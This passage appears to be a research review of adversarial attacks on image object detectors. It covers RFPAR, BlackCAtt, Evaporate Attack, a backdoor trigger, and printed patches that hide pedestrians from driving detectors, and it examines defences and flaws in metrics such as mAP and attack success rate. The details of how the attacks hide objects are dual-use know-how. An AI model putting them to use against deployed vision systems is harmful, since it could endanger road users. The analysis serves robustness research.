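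By a rough estimate, the higher patience setting explains about half of the extra queries the attack used on YOLOv8n compared with ResNeXt50. On ResNeXt50, the attack changed 138 colour values at six per cycle, so it ran for about 23 cycles and used 23 × 3 = 69 queries waiting without improvement. On YOLOv8n at α = 0.05, it changed 2,043 values at 84 per cycle, so it ran for about 24 cycles and used 24 × 20 = 480 queries waiting. That is 411 more, out of a total gap of 812 queries. The estimate assumes a typical image size and that no pixel was changed twice.

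The limit on cycles also affects the average number of queries. When Song and colleagues raised it from 100 to 200 for transformer-based classifiers, the average on DeiT-B rose from 676 to 1,161 queries and the success rate from 60.2 to 84.3 per cent. The higher average is nearly as many queries as the attack needed on YOLOv8n. The detectors are probably harder for RFPAR because it has to hide several objects in most images, but these averages don't show how much harder.

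### Capping the number of queries

Song and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to limit how many queries a user can make in a short time. They suggest a limit of about 1,000 for detectors and transformer-based classifiers, and 400 for convolutional classifiers, because RFPAR needs more queries than that on average.

RFPAR may still work under a 1,000-query cap even though its average is higher, because some images take far fewer queries. The YOLOv8n figures imply roughly 50 queries per cycle, so the two-object example, with three batches of pixels, would have taken about 150. RFPAR also builds up its changes gradually, so an attacker who has to stop after 1,000 queries keeps whatever the attack has hidden by then. Song and colleagues didn't run the attack with the cap.

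In the later segmentation experiments, which had a limit of 1,000 queries, RFPAR lowered PSPNet's mean IoU between predicted and true regions from 0.793 to 0.153 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Song and colleagues introduced SegPAR in the same paper because they considered RFPAR inefficient with queries, and SegPAR lowered the mean IoU to 0.057. Both attacks changed 3 to 5 per cent of the pixels, roughly 20 times the share in the COCO experiment, so these results don't apply directly to detectors. They do show that 1,000 queries can be enough for a damaging attack when the attacker may change that many pixels.

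A cap is also inconvenient for ordinary users, since a video application running at 30 frames per second makes 1,000 queries in about 33 seconds. A service could instead look for long series of nearly identical images, but ordinary video produces these too. A cap also doesn't limit an attacker who can run their own copy of the detector.

### Adversarial training

The second proposal is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images labelled with the correct answers. Song and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. It lowered RFPAR's success rate, but the attack still worked about half the time. RFPAR succeeded on 46.3 per cent of images against an adversarially trained ViT, using 1,452 queries, and on 57.4 per cent against an adversarially trained ResNeXt101, using 626 queries. Against models without this training, it succeeded on 64.1 per cent for ViT-B and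 95.3 per cent for ResNeXt50.

For detectors, the evidence comes mostly from white-box attacks that limit the size of the change. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) trained YOLOv4 on images altered to attack its objectness score and other parts of its output. This training raised mAP under attacks on the objectness score, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, by up to 0.21 on KITTI, a driving dataset, and by up to 0.12 on traffic images from COCO.

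Some early defences only appeared to work. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested several with an attack that takes smaller gradient steps. One of them, AARD, had a reported mAP of 0.415 under attack at an IoU threshold of 0.50. With the smaller steps and the same L-infinity limit of 8/255, its mAP was 0.007, lower than the 0.013 of an SSD with no defence.

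Other defences worked better, and Li and colleagues found a way to improve them. Most detectors start from an image network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues started from one that had been adversarially trained, then adversarially trained the whole detector. With this method, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 kept an mAP of 0.322 under an attack that reduced the ordinary version to 0.001, but its clean mAP fell from 0.804 to 0.697.

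*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested a white-box attack designed to make objects vanish, which is closer to RFPAR's goal. The attack reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP to 0.009 at an IoU threshold of 0.50, while an adversarially trained SSD kept 0.331. Adversarial training also lowered mAP on clean images from 0.787 to 0.641.

Lébé and colleagues also limited how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. Combined with adversarial training, this raised the score against the vanishing attack only slightly, to 0.347. The training hadn't included the vanishing attack or three others in the test. The gains were larger against those three, with mAP rising from 0.384 to 0.537 under one that changes labels. On KITTI, a version with limited layers and no adversarial training scored 0.763 under a weaker vanishing attack, compared with 0.327 for the ordinary SSD, and lost no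 accuracy on unattacked images.

None of these tests involved changing a few pixels completely. The vanishing attack on the adversarially trained SSD had an L2 limit of 5, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes. That allows 25 colour values to go from 0 to 1, or about eight pixels to go from black to white. RFPAR changes about 2,000 values, many of them by a large amount. According to *PBCAT* (2025), training against faint changes across the whole image may work poorly against other types of attack, such as visible patches. The same could be true of scattered pixel changes like RFPAR's. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress on defending detectors lags behind progress on defending classifiers, partly for lack of standard tests.

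The SegPAR experiments come closest to the missing test, since they include RFPAR without scores against adversarially trained segmentation models. On Cityscapes, adversarial training raised DeepLabV3's mean IoU under this attack from 0.176 to 0.483. On the smaller photographs of PASCAL VOC, the gain was only from 0.466 to 0.543. Song and colleagues suspect that image size is part of the reason, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to search through. COCO photographs are much closer in size to those of PASCAL VOC than to those of Cityscapes, so if the same holds for detectors, adversarial training may protect them only slightly against RFPAR on COCO.

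## RFPAR on Argoverse driving video: most objects vanish while mAP falls by 0.05

Song and colleagues also tested RFPAR on a video picked at random from Argoverse, a driving dataset. The frames were 1920 by 1200 pixels, and the detector was YOLOv8 (presumably YOLOv8n, as on COCO). RFPAR removed a slightly larger share of the objects than on COCO, but mAP fell by only 0.05.

| | COCO | Argoverse |
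|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fall in mAP | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Average queries | 1,270 | 1,906 |
| Share of pixels changed, as published | 0.02% | 0.10% |

RFPAR changed more pixels per image on Argoverse than on COCO, but a smaller share of each image. It changed 2,304 pixels, or 0.10 per cent, of each Argoverse frame, compared with about 681 pixels, or 0.22 per cent, of each COCO image by the previous section's recalculation. The last row of the table uses the doubtful COCO figure instead, which makes the Argoverse share look five times as large as the COCO share. The Argoverse figure fits the method. At a pixel rate of 0.05, RFPAR changes 78 pixels per batch in a frame of this size, so 2,304 pixels is about 30 batches, at roughly 64 queries each.

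### What the Argoverse labels cover

The recordings come from Argo AI, a self-driving car company, and originally lacked dense 2D bounding boxes. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) added them for the front camera at 30 frames per second. They labelled eight of COCO's 80 classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, truck, traffic light and stop sign.

COCO's photographs show all sorts of everyday scenes, while an Argoverse frame shows a city street, often with many objects in the distance. Li, Wang and Ramanan ran Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network on both datasets:

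| Objects | mAP on COCO | mAP on Argoverse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.376 | 0.306 |
| Large | 0.503 | 0.524 |
| Medium | 0.414 | 0.331 |
| Small | 0.207 | 0.122 |

The detector does slightly better on large objects in Argoverse than in COCO, so its lower overall score on Argoverse comes from small and medium objects.

The removal rate of 0.94 comes from one video, which is a small sample. The validation set has 24 videos, according to *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), and 15,062 frames, according to Ultralytics' *Argoverse Dataset* page. That averages about 628 frames per video, or 21 seconds at 30 frames per second. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same cars in nearly the same places, so a video of another street could give a different result.

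### Many objects in few classes, or little mAP to lose

Song and colleagues attribute the small fall in mAP to class imbalance. mAP weights every class equally, so if most objects belong to one class, the attack can remove many of them while the other classes keep mAP from falling much.

An attack can remove most objects and lower mAP by only 0.05 if most of the objects belong to one class. Suppose all eight classes have an AP of 0.40, and the attack hides every car and nothing else. AP for cars falls to zero and mAP falls by 0.40 / 8 = 0.05, the published figure. But the removal rate would be 0.94 only if cars made up 94 of every 100 detected objects. In *Argoverse* (2019), the paper that introduced the recordings, vehicles are "more than 70%" of the objects tracked in 3D. If they were 70 of every 100 objects that YOLOv8 detected, an attack that removed 94 would have to hide at least 24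 of the 30 others, and AP for the other classes would probably fall too.

The 3D labels are only a rough guide to what YOLOv8 detects, and cars may well dominate its confident detections more than they dominate the labels. But an uneven mix of classes can explain the small drop in mAP only if the attack hides a much larger share of the common class than of the rare ones, and nothing in RFPAR's reward favours any class over another. If the attack hid the same share of every class, the number of cars would make no difference. The explanation is also weaker if some classes are missing from the video, because with only four classes present, losing all the cars would lower mAP by 0.10.

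Another possibility is that mAP was low to begin with. Song and colleagues give the fall but not the clean value, in either the main text or the appendices of the NeurIPS version, so the share of mAP that the attack destroyed is unknown:

| If the clean mAP was | a fall of 0.05 is a loss of |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 71% |

On COCO, YOLOv8n lost 72 per cent of its mAP at a similar removal rate. The 0.05 drop on Argoverse would be the same share only if YOLOv8n's clean mAP there were about 0.07, which seems too low. YOLOv8n and the Mask R-CNN in the comparison above have almost the same mAP on COCO (0.373 and 0.376), which suggests that YOLOv8n's clean mAP on Argoverse as a whole is near 0.30.

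YOLOv8n could have scored well below that on this video, though. By default, YOLOv8 scales a picture so that its longer side is 640 pixels. This shrinks an Argoverse frame to 640 by 400 pixels and a distant car from 30 pixels wide to 10. Song and colleagues don't give their input size. A single video may also be harder than average. A low clean mAP could therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

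### Halving every score

Low-scoring boxes may explain why mAP and the removal rate disagree on COCO, and they could also contribute to the disagreement here. For example, a detector might find all four cars on a street, with scores of 0.92, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.58, and also report a fifth "car" on a billboard with a score of 0.64. Three of the real cars rank above the billboard and one ranks below it, so AP is 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95.

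Now suppose an attack halves every score. The real cars score 0.46, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.29, and the billboard scores 0.32. The order is the same as before, so AP changes only if the evaluation discards some of the boxes:

| Boxes kept | AP before | AP after | Cars still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001, as in measuring YOLO's mAP | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Above 0.25, YOLOv8's default | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 |
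| Above 0.5, as in RFPAR's count | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0 |

An evaluation that combined the first and third rows would find that every car had vanished and that mAP had not changed.

RFPAR stops once no object has a confidence score above 0.5, so it doesn't go on to lower a car's score from 0.45 to 0.05. A user who runs YOLOv8 at its default threshold of 0.25 might therefore still see many of the objects that the removal rate counts as gone.

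The example is simpler than a real evaluation, where an attack will not lower every score by the same factor. AP is computed by ranking a class's boxes from all frames together. If the score for a real car drops from 0.90 to 0.40 while a false detection in another frame stays at 0.45, the real car now ranks below the false detection and AP falls. This may be why YOLOv8n lost much of its mAP on COCO, even if the evaluation kept low-scoring boxes.

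Low scores in the clean image also matter, because the removal rate covers only objects that score above 0.5 there. Song and colleagues' example Argoverse frame has five such objects, and the attack hides them all. If the detector also gives a distant traffic light a score of 0.30, the attack can succeed without hiding it, and the light still adds to mAP if the evaluation keeps its box. This is more likely on Argoverse than on COCO because Argoverse has many small objects. It would also support Song and colleagues' own explanation, because rare classes could survive by scoring too low to be targets.

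The published numbers are not enough to tell these causes apart. Song and colleagues' explanation is possible, but a clean mAP below 0.30 combined with many low-scoring boxes fits the result at least as well. The clean mAP, the AP for each class and the threshold used to compute them would probably show which explanation is right.

### When mAP exaggerates the harm

On Argoverse, the attack looks weaker when measured by mAP than by removal rate. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mAP makes a different kind of attack, printed patches that hide pedestrians from a car's detector, look more dangerous than it is.

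A patch can make the detector draw one box around a pedestrian's head and another around the legs. If neither box has an IoU of at least 0.50 with the box for the whole person, the evaluation counts two false positives and a missed pedestrian.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 160 pixels high, and the detector's only box is equally wide but covers just the top 75 pixels. The IoU is 75/160 = 0.47, so this also counts as a miss, although the detector has found a person.

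Cao and colleagues argue that a car would slow down or stop in both cases. The usual attack success rate, which is the share of objects without a matching detection, has the same problem because it uses the same IoU limit. They propose the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) instead. A person counts as hidden only if

IoU(person's box, detected box) = 0 for every detected box,

and PASR is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person. Cao and colleagues take the detector's boxes on the clean images as the truth, and leave out images in which it found nobody.

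Suppose an attack completely hides one of five pedestrians in one photograph, and in a second photograph shrinks the only pedestrian's box to the head and shoulders. PASR is 50 per cent, because only the first photograph counts. If we count pedestrians instead, with an IoU limit of 0.50, the attack hid two of six, or 33 per cent.

The choice of measure can change which attack looks stronger. Cao and colleagues prepared patches on YOLOv2, tested them on Faster R-CNN, and averaged the results over eight datasets. They compared their own patch with random noise and 13 earlier designs. The table includes two of those designs, AdvPatch and T-SEA. If the detector's output did not change at all, its mAP here would be 1.00.

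| Patch | mAP | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.83 | 23% |
| AdvPatch | 0.75 | 32% |
| T-SEA | 0.53 | 26% |
| Cao and colleagues' patch | 0.27 | 47% |

T-SEA lowers mAP far more than random noise does, but its PASR is only three percentage points higher than that of noise and is lower than AdvPatch's. Most of T-SEA's effect on Faster R-CNN therefore seems to come from broken or badly fitting boxes. Random noise also has a surprisingly high PASR, so a high PASR is hard to interpret without a baseline.

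PASR also has problems. Its standard for counting a person as hidden is very strict, but its standard for counting an attack on an image as successful is lenient, since one hidden person is enough. If an attack hid each pedestrian independently with a probability of 0.1, PASR would be 10 per cent in images with one pedestrian and 65 per cent in images with ten. In a crowd, PASR may also count a missed pedestrian as found because a neighbour's box overlaps them.

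The two problems with mAP that Cao and colleagues describe don't inflate RFPAR's removal rate, which is based on a count of boxes scoring above 0.5, wherever they are. A box around only a pedestrian's head and shoulders still counts as a detection. If one box splits into two that both score above 0.5, the count rises and the attack looks less successful. The count's main weakness is that a box whose score falls just below 0.5 is treated as removed, even if it still surrounds the object.

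### A near-zero mAP with most objects still detected

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in a different type of attack, the backdoor attack. The attacker interferes with the detector's training so that it later misses any object carrying a trigger, here a small blue square. One existing method, UBA, does this by setting the width and height of triggered objects' boxes to zero in the training data.

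UBA's developers judged it by how far mAP fell on images with triggers. Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the triggered objects disappeared:

| Detector | mAP, no triggers | mAP, with triggers | Objects counted as gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.376 | 0.049 | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.204 | 0.038 | 44% |
| DINO | 0.416 | 0.002 | 98% |

On FCOS, UBA cut mAP by 87 per cent, but the detector still found more than two-thirds of the objects. Dunnett and colleagues found duplicate detections and stray boxes near the targets, probably because of the zero-sized boxes in training. These extra boxes lower precision without hiding any objects, as false detections did in the GARSDC example. On DINO, an end-to-end detector, mAP was low because objects did disappear.

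The 29 per cent may even be too high, because it includes objects that the detector relabelled and objects whose box no longer reached an IoU of 0.50. But the two measurements may not use the same images. Dunnett and colleagues describe testing disappearance with a trigger on one object at a time, whereas UBA's mAP test puts a trigger on every object. More objects might vanish when all of them carry triggers, so the set-up could explain part of the gap on FCOS, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

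Together with the Argoverse result, this means that neither a small nor a large fall in mAP shows whether most objects have vanished.

### How attack studies use driving datasets

Attack research uses several driving datasets, including Argoverse, and studies tend to reduce them in different ways. Choi and Tian, who used gradients to attack YOLOv4, reduced KITTI to three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian). KITTI's test images have no public labels, so they split the 7,481 training images in half and used one half for validation. Their second dataset consists of COCO images with the same eight classes as Argoverse. They trained YOLOv4 on each dataset before attacking it and measured mAP only at an IoU of 0.50. Song and colleagues used a ready-made detector and averaged mAP over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

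Cao and colleagues used KITTI, BDD100K, nuScenes and other datasets, but only for pedestrians, and kept only images in which YOLOv3 found at least one. The table shows the results for a patch they prepared on SSD, averaged over seven other detectors. The last column is the usual success rate, with an IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Dataset | Image size | Images | mAP | PASR | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
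| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 1,769 | 0.516 | 53% | 47% |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 1,689 | 0.290 | 77% | 70% |
| nuScenes | 1,600 × 900 | 7,804 | 0.297 | 74% | 69% |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 1,968 | 0.431 | 63% | 55% |

PASR is higher than the usual success rate on all four datasets, even though its condition for each person is stricter, because it counts an image as a success if even one person vanishes. This could also explain some of the difference between datasets, since the patch has more chances when an image contains more pedestrians.

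The attack's success doesn't consistently rise or fall with image size. PASR is lowest on KITTI, which has the smallest images, and second lowest on A2D2, which has the largest. However, Cao and colleagues found that patches prepared on small photographs work less well in driving scenes, where pedestrians fill less of the frame. To compensate, they padded half of the training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so the people stayed the same size but filled less of the image.

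All these tests score each picture separately, even when it comes from a video.

### From missed boxes to a car that fails to brake

A driving system can keep track of a pedestrian even if the detector misses them in one frame. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame, so after following a pedestrian for ten frames, it can estimate where they will be in the eleventh.

Such systems have to cope with gaps even when nobody is attacking them, because many detectors can't keep up with the camera. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li and colleagues compared a detector's boxes with where the objects were when it finished processing a frame, rather than where they were in the frame itself. Its mAP fell from 0.380 to 0.062. Choosing which frames to process, tracking objects and predicting their movement raised it to 0.178. These experiments involved no attack, but they show how much a system can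 recover from missing or outdated detections, and that single-frame mAP is a poor measure of this recovery.

For tracking, the number of consecutive frames in which the detector misses an object matters more than the share of frames with a miss. Suppose RFPAR hides a pedestrian in each frame with a probability of 0.94, independently of the other frames. The chance that the detector misses the pedestrian for ten frames in a row, or a third of a second, is then 0.94¹⁰ = 0.54, and the chance for a whole second is 0.16. But misses probably cluster because neighbouring frames are so similar, so some pedestrians could stay hidden much longer while others are seen often. Song and colleagues do not report how long objects stay hidden, and they did not connect YOLOv8 to a tracker.

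RFPAR is also far too slow to use on a moving car. At 30 queries per second, 1,906 queries take 64 seconds, and by then the camera has recorded more than 1,900 new frames. Pixel changes that worked on many frames would solve this problem, but Song and colleagues didn't test whether changes found for one frame work on the next. The attacker would also have to alter the digital image between the camera and the detector.

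Printed patches avoid both problems, and Cao and colleagues measured the gaps in detection they cause. They filmed from a car driving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch printed on A4 paper on their chest. With a blank sheet, the detector found the person reliably, with scores above 0.9. With their patch, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for up to 69 frames in a row, or 2.30 seconds. The longest gaps with three earlier patches lasted 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

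The long gap began when the car was about 4 metres away and lasted until it reached the person. Covering 4 metres takes about two seconds at 7 km/h but 0.29 seconds at 50 km/h, when the car would have had to start braking long before. The test therefore provides little evidence about normal traffic speeds. Even at 7 km/h, the detector must have found the person at least once shortly before the gap, and a tracker could have used that detection.

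Cao and colleagues recorded the video on a phone and analysed the detector's output, without testing a braking system. They assume that a car would stop for a badly fitting box and might not stop for a person with no box. They defend their strict measure by citing safety rules such as FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, under which a car must pass every required test run. But these runs check whether the car brakes in time, and a car can pass even if its detector misses the pedestrian in some frames.

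## BlackCAtt and Evaporate Attack: hiding objects without seeing confidence scores

Evaporate Attack hides objects using only the positions and labels of the boxes that a detector returns, whereas PRFA, GARSDC and RFPAR also need confidence scores. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors* that the attack hid every object in 84 per cent of cases on YOLOv3 and in 48 per cent on Faster R-CNN.

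Hiding every object in an image is a demanding standard. If each image held seven objects, the COCO average, and they vanished independently, the attack would have needed to remove each one with probability 0.975 on YOLOv3 and 0.90 on Faster R-CNN.

Evaporate Attack appeared in July 2020, 15 months before the PRFA paper claimed the first query-based black-box attack on detectors. Liang and colleagues repeated that claim in the 2022 GARSDC paper. Kuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) also preceded PRFA with *A discrete cosine transform-based query efficient attack on black-box object detectors*, which used queries to make YOLOv3 and Amazon's online service Rekognition mislabel chosen objects. PRFA may still be the first attack of this kind to use confidence scores.

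### Searching without scores

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has lowered the detector's confidence. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) describes the same difficulty with classifiers. Small trial changes don't affect the label, so the attacker can't use them to estimate a gradient, and the quantity the attacker is trying to minimise changes in jumps rather than gradually.

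An attacker targeting a classifier can score a noise pattern by how strong it must be to flip the label. A pattern that flips the label at a strength of 0.05 is better than one that needs 0.08. Each measurement takes several queries, because the attacker has to try different strengths to find the lowest one that works.

Even without scores, a detector's output gives the attacker some graded feedback. In a street scene with a dog, a person and a car, a change that hides the car cuts the number of boxes from three to two, so the attacker can keep that change and work on hiding the other two objects. The boxes' positions can also show that a change is having some effect. Evaporate Attack uses an optimisation algorithm that works from the boxes' positions and labels. *针对车载环境感知系统的对抗样本生成方法* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on white-box attacks against the cameras of trams and cars,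 criticises it for needing too many queries.

Many attackers don't have to work without confidence scores. According to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), which tests black-box attacks for practical use, online vision services often return them, and label-only attacks are generally less efficient.

### The pixels that are enough for a detection

BlackCAtt, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, finds the pixels a detection depends on and changes only those. It looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set. A set is sufficient if the detector still reports the object when every other pixel is replaced with a neutral masking value, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

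BlackCAtt finds such a set with ReX, a tool that covers parts of the image and checks whether the detector still reports the object. ReX repeats this test many times to rank the pixels by how much they contribute to the detection, then uses the ranking to extract a sufficient set. BlackCAtt can also take its ranking from DRISE, which covers random parts of the image.

On YOLOv11n, 62 per cent of the sets lay at least partly outside the object's bounding box, compared with 63 per cent on RT-DETR-L, an end-to-end DETR-type detector, and about 75 per cent on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. An attack that searches only inside the boxes, as PRFA does, can therefore miss pixels that the detection depends on.

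Most of the sets don't extend far beyond the box, though. On YOLOv11n, fewer than 1 per cent lay entirely outside it, and on average across all 5,437 images, about 86 per cent of a set's pixels were inside. The share inside rose with confidence, from 53 per cent for detections scoring below 0.29 to 94 per cent for those above 0.91. The detector seems to rely on an object's surroundings mainly when its confidence is low.

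The paper's clearest example is a photograph of a cake. The box covers most of the picture, yet disturbing only the pixels outside it makes the detection disappear. But YOLOv11n gave the cake a score of just 0.273, so a drop of 0.023 was enough to take it below the default confidence threshold of 0.25. A clock is better evidence because its score was 0.49. Blurring, shifting or adding noise to the pixels outside its box hid it too, while changing their brightness only lowered its score.

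Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested such one-off changes on a large scale, using one query for each. On YOLOv11n, disturbing the part of the set inside the box removed 7.8 per cent of the detections, and disturbing the part outside removed 3.3 per cent. The successful changes averaged about 3,000 pixels inside the box and 950 outside. On Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-L, no single type of change removed the detection in more than 18 images.

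### From a pixel set to an attack

The full attack tries many changes. It has two versions, both of which add random noise to the image. The blended version works like this:

1. **Combine two maps.** Add ReX's map of the pixels that support the detection to a second map, which ReX makes with "no detection" as its target.
2. **Try three areas.** Add noise to the part of the pixel set outside the box, then to the part inside, then to the whole set. Repeat at different strengths, with one query each time.
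3. **Keep the best result** for each goal: removing the box, changing its label or adding a new one.
4. **Shrink the change.** Lower the strength of the noise step by step, to as little as 5 per cent of its starting value, and limit it to the highest-ranked pixels, starting with the top 1 per cent.

The second version needs only the first map. It picks between 3 and 15 of the map's peaks and fades the noise out around each of them. At a given pixel, it multiplies the noise by

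a₁ exp(−d₁² / 2σ₁²) + a₂ exp(−d₂² / 2σ₂²) + …,

where d is the pixel's distance from a peak, σ sets the width of the noisy area and a is the map's value at the peak. Around a single peak, the noise has 61 per cent of its full strength at a distance of σ and 14 per cent at 2σ. We call this the Gaussian version, after the bell-shaped curve in the formula.

Both versions of BlackCAtt work without confidence scores because the attacker uses a map made before the attack starts to choose which pixels to try. After each attempt, the attacker only needs to see whether the box has gone, not whether a failed attempt came close.

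### Label-only results

The first version of the paper gives success rates for YOLOv11n under two limits. One caps LPIPS, which uses a trained network's internal features to measure how different two images look. (The cap is 0.005 in the table but 0.05 in the text.) The other caps L2 at 10/255, or 0.039, which here applies to the typical change per colour value over the whole image. Each cell gives the rate under the LPIPS limit, then under the L2 limit.

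| Attack | Box removed | Label changed | Box added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| Noise around the edge of the box | 10.0% / 11.8% | 4.4% / 5.8% | 23.1% / 4.6% |
| BlackCAtt, blended | 28.4% / 32.7% | 17.2% / 22.6% | 49.8% / 25.3% |
| BlackCAtt, Gaussian (ReX) | 31.2% / 25.1% | 18.6% / 15.1% | 47.5% / 19.8% |
| BlackCAtt, Gaussian (DRISE) | 32.7% / 27.8% | 21.8% / 18.8% | 53.3% / 26.4% |

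Without seeing confidence scores, BlackCAtt removed a single box in a quarter to a third of images. It succeeded two to three times as often as noise around the edge of the box, so the pixel sets seem to help. But both comparison attacks were simple noise, and a label-only search such as Evaporate Attack would have been a harder test.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues call adding a box the easiest goal. The table supports this under the LPIPS limit. Under the L2 limit, however, all three versions of BlackCAtt removed boxes more often than they added them, so which goal is easier can depend on how one measures the change to the image.

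The label-only rates for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-L appear only as curves. BlackCAtt beat both kinds of noise on all three detectors. RT-DETR-L was the most resistant, and Faster R-CNN was the most easily made to add a box. The Gaussian version with DRISE's map was generally the best at removal, but on Faster R-CNN the Gaussian version did better with ReX's map.

RT-DETR-L's resistance may partly come from the choice of images. Each detector was tested only on images in which it reported exactly one object, so the set of images differed between detectors. In the analysis of the pixel sets, 95 per cent of RT-DETR-L's detections scored above 0.82, compared with 56 per cent of YOLOv11n's. To hide an object, an attack must lower a score of 0.95 much further than a score of 0.40, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that successful attacks on more confident detections generally needed larger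 changes. Comparing the detectors on objects with similar starting scores would show how much of the difference comes from their design.

### Why disturbing a sufficient set can fail

An object can have more than one sufficient set. Suppose a detector would report a dog from either its head or its body alone. If ReX finds the head and the attacker covers it with noise, the detector can still report the dog from its body. Earlier work on image classifiers found that many images have several independent sets, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of BlackCAtt's failures, since it attacks only one set per object.

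This also weakens their description of the attacks as fully explainable. A sufficient set is enough to produce a detection, but an attacker needs to know what is necessary for one. The team proposes using sets that are both necessary and sufficient, which ReX can also compute. Even then, the set would show where to put the noise but not why one random pattern works and another fails.

### Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS with scores

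In a separate experiment, Navaratnarajah and colleagues gave the attackers confidence scores and re-tested two attacks covered earlier. On YOLOv11n, again with one detection per image, Square Attack removed the box in 27.7 per cent of images and PRFA in 17.7 per cent. Sparse-RS did so in 76.9 per cent.

Sparse-RS is a random search that can change only a small number of pixels, but can change each by any amount. At each step it swaps some of its chosen pixels for others, or gives them new colours, and keeps the change if the loss falls. Here it could change up to 0.5 per cent of the image, or 1,536 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. That is more than twice as many as RFPAR changed on COCO.

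Sparse-RS had a much higher success rate than Square Attack and PRFA, but it didn't have the same limit on the size of its changes, so the rate doesn't show that it searches better. Square Attack and PRFA had an L2 limit of 4/255, or 0.016. In two further tests, on RT-DETR-L and on images with several detections, Sparse-RS's changes measured about 0.041 on the same scale, 2.6 times that limit. Its changes were also far more visible. In the test with several detections, the average LPIPS after removing a box was 0.244 for Sparse-RS and 0.023 for Square Attack. PRFA's lower rate is a fairer comparison with Square Attack's, since both had the same limit.

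The limit was also much tighter than in PRFA's original tests, which probably explains much of why Square Attack fails on most images here.

All three attacks did worse on RT-DETR-L. Square Attack removed the box in 8.1 per cent of images, PRFA in 2.3 per cent and Sparse-RS in 18.0 per cent. RT-DETR-L therefore resists score-based attacks as well as label-only ones.

### Removing, relabelling and adding boxes

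The three goals differ more than the attacks do:

| Square Attack's goal | YOLOv11n | RT-DETR-L |
|---|---|---|
| Add a box | 79.2% | 93.9% |
| Remove the box | 27.7% | 8.1% |
| Change the label | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The order is the same on both detectors, but the gap between adding and removing is much wider on RT-DETR-L. A detector can therefore resist attacks that remove real objects but still be vulnerable to attacks that add false ones. A single "attack success rate" that combined the three goals would depend mostly on how many new boxes appeared.

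Kuang and colleagues, by contrast, report that their attack could make YOLOv3 and Rekognition recognise any chosen object as any other class. It builds on Boundary Attack++, a label-only method that starts from an image with the desired wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping that label. The attack therefore succeeds from the start and uses its queries to make the change smaller. Square Attack starts from the original image and has to reach the wrong label within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Its low relabelling rates above therefore apply only to small changes, and an attacker who accepts larger ones could do much better.

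### Restricting other attacks to the pixel set

When confidence scores are available, BlackCAtt's pixel set can also limit where another attack searches. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report that restricting Square Attack to these pixels on YOLOv11n cut the average share of colour values it changed from 98.7 to 7.2 per cent, with a similar success rate.

This reduces the area changed but does not necessarily make the change weaker. In the other two tests, the restricted version still used nearly all of its L2 allowance when removing boxes. The same allowance spread over 7.2 per cent of the values instead of 98.7 per cent lets each value change about 3.7 times as much. In the test on images with several detections, LPIPS fell only from 0.023 to 0.020, so the restricted change was barely less visible by that measure.

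On RT-DETR-L the restriction also made the attack much less successful. Square Attack's removal rate fell from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent, while its average number of queries fell from 368 to 17. These averages evidently include only successful runs. PRFA's relabelling attack, which never succeeded on RT-DETR-L, has an average of exactly 3,500 queries, apparently the maximum, yet attacks that failed on more than 90 per cent of images have averages of only a few hundred. If the restricted attack succeeded mainly on the easiest images, its average would therefore fall even if the search were no faster.

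Square Attack's average of 274 queries for removing a box on YOLOv11n also excludes failed runs. If every failed run used 3,500 queries, the average over all runs would be about 2,600. That is much closer to the averages of 3,192 to 3,786 queries in PRFA's original tests, which include failed runs.

### The cost of finding the pixels

BlackCAtt's blended version takes about 470 queries and its Gaussian version about 219, not counting the about 2,125 queries that ReX needs to find the pixel set.

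| Version | Queries counted | With the pixel set |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 470 | 2,595 |
| Gaussian | 219 | 2,344 |

The blended version's true total could be higher, because it needs a second map. For the restricted Square Attack on RT-DETR-L, the total is about 2,140 queries rather than 17. That is nearly six times the average for the ordinary Square Attack, which runs on the whole image.

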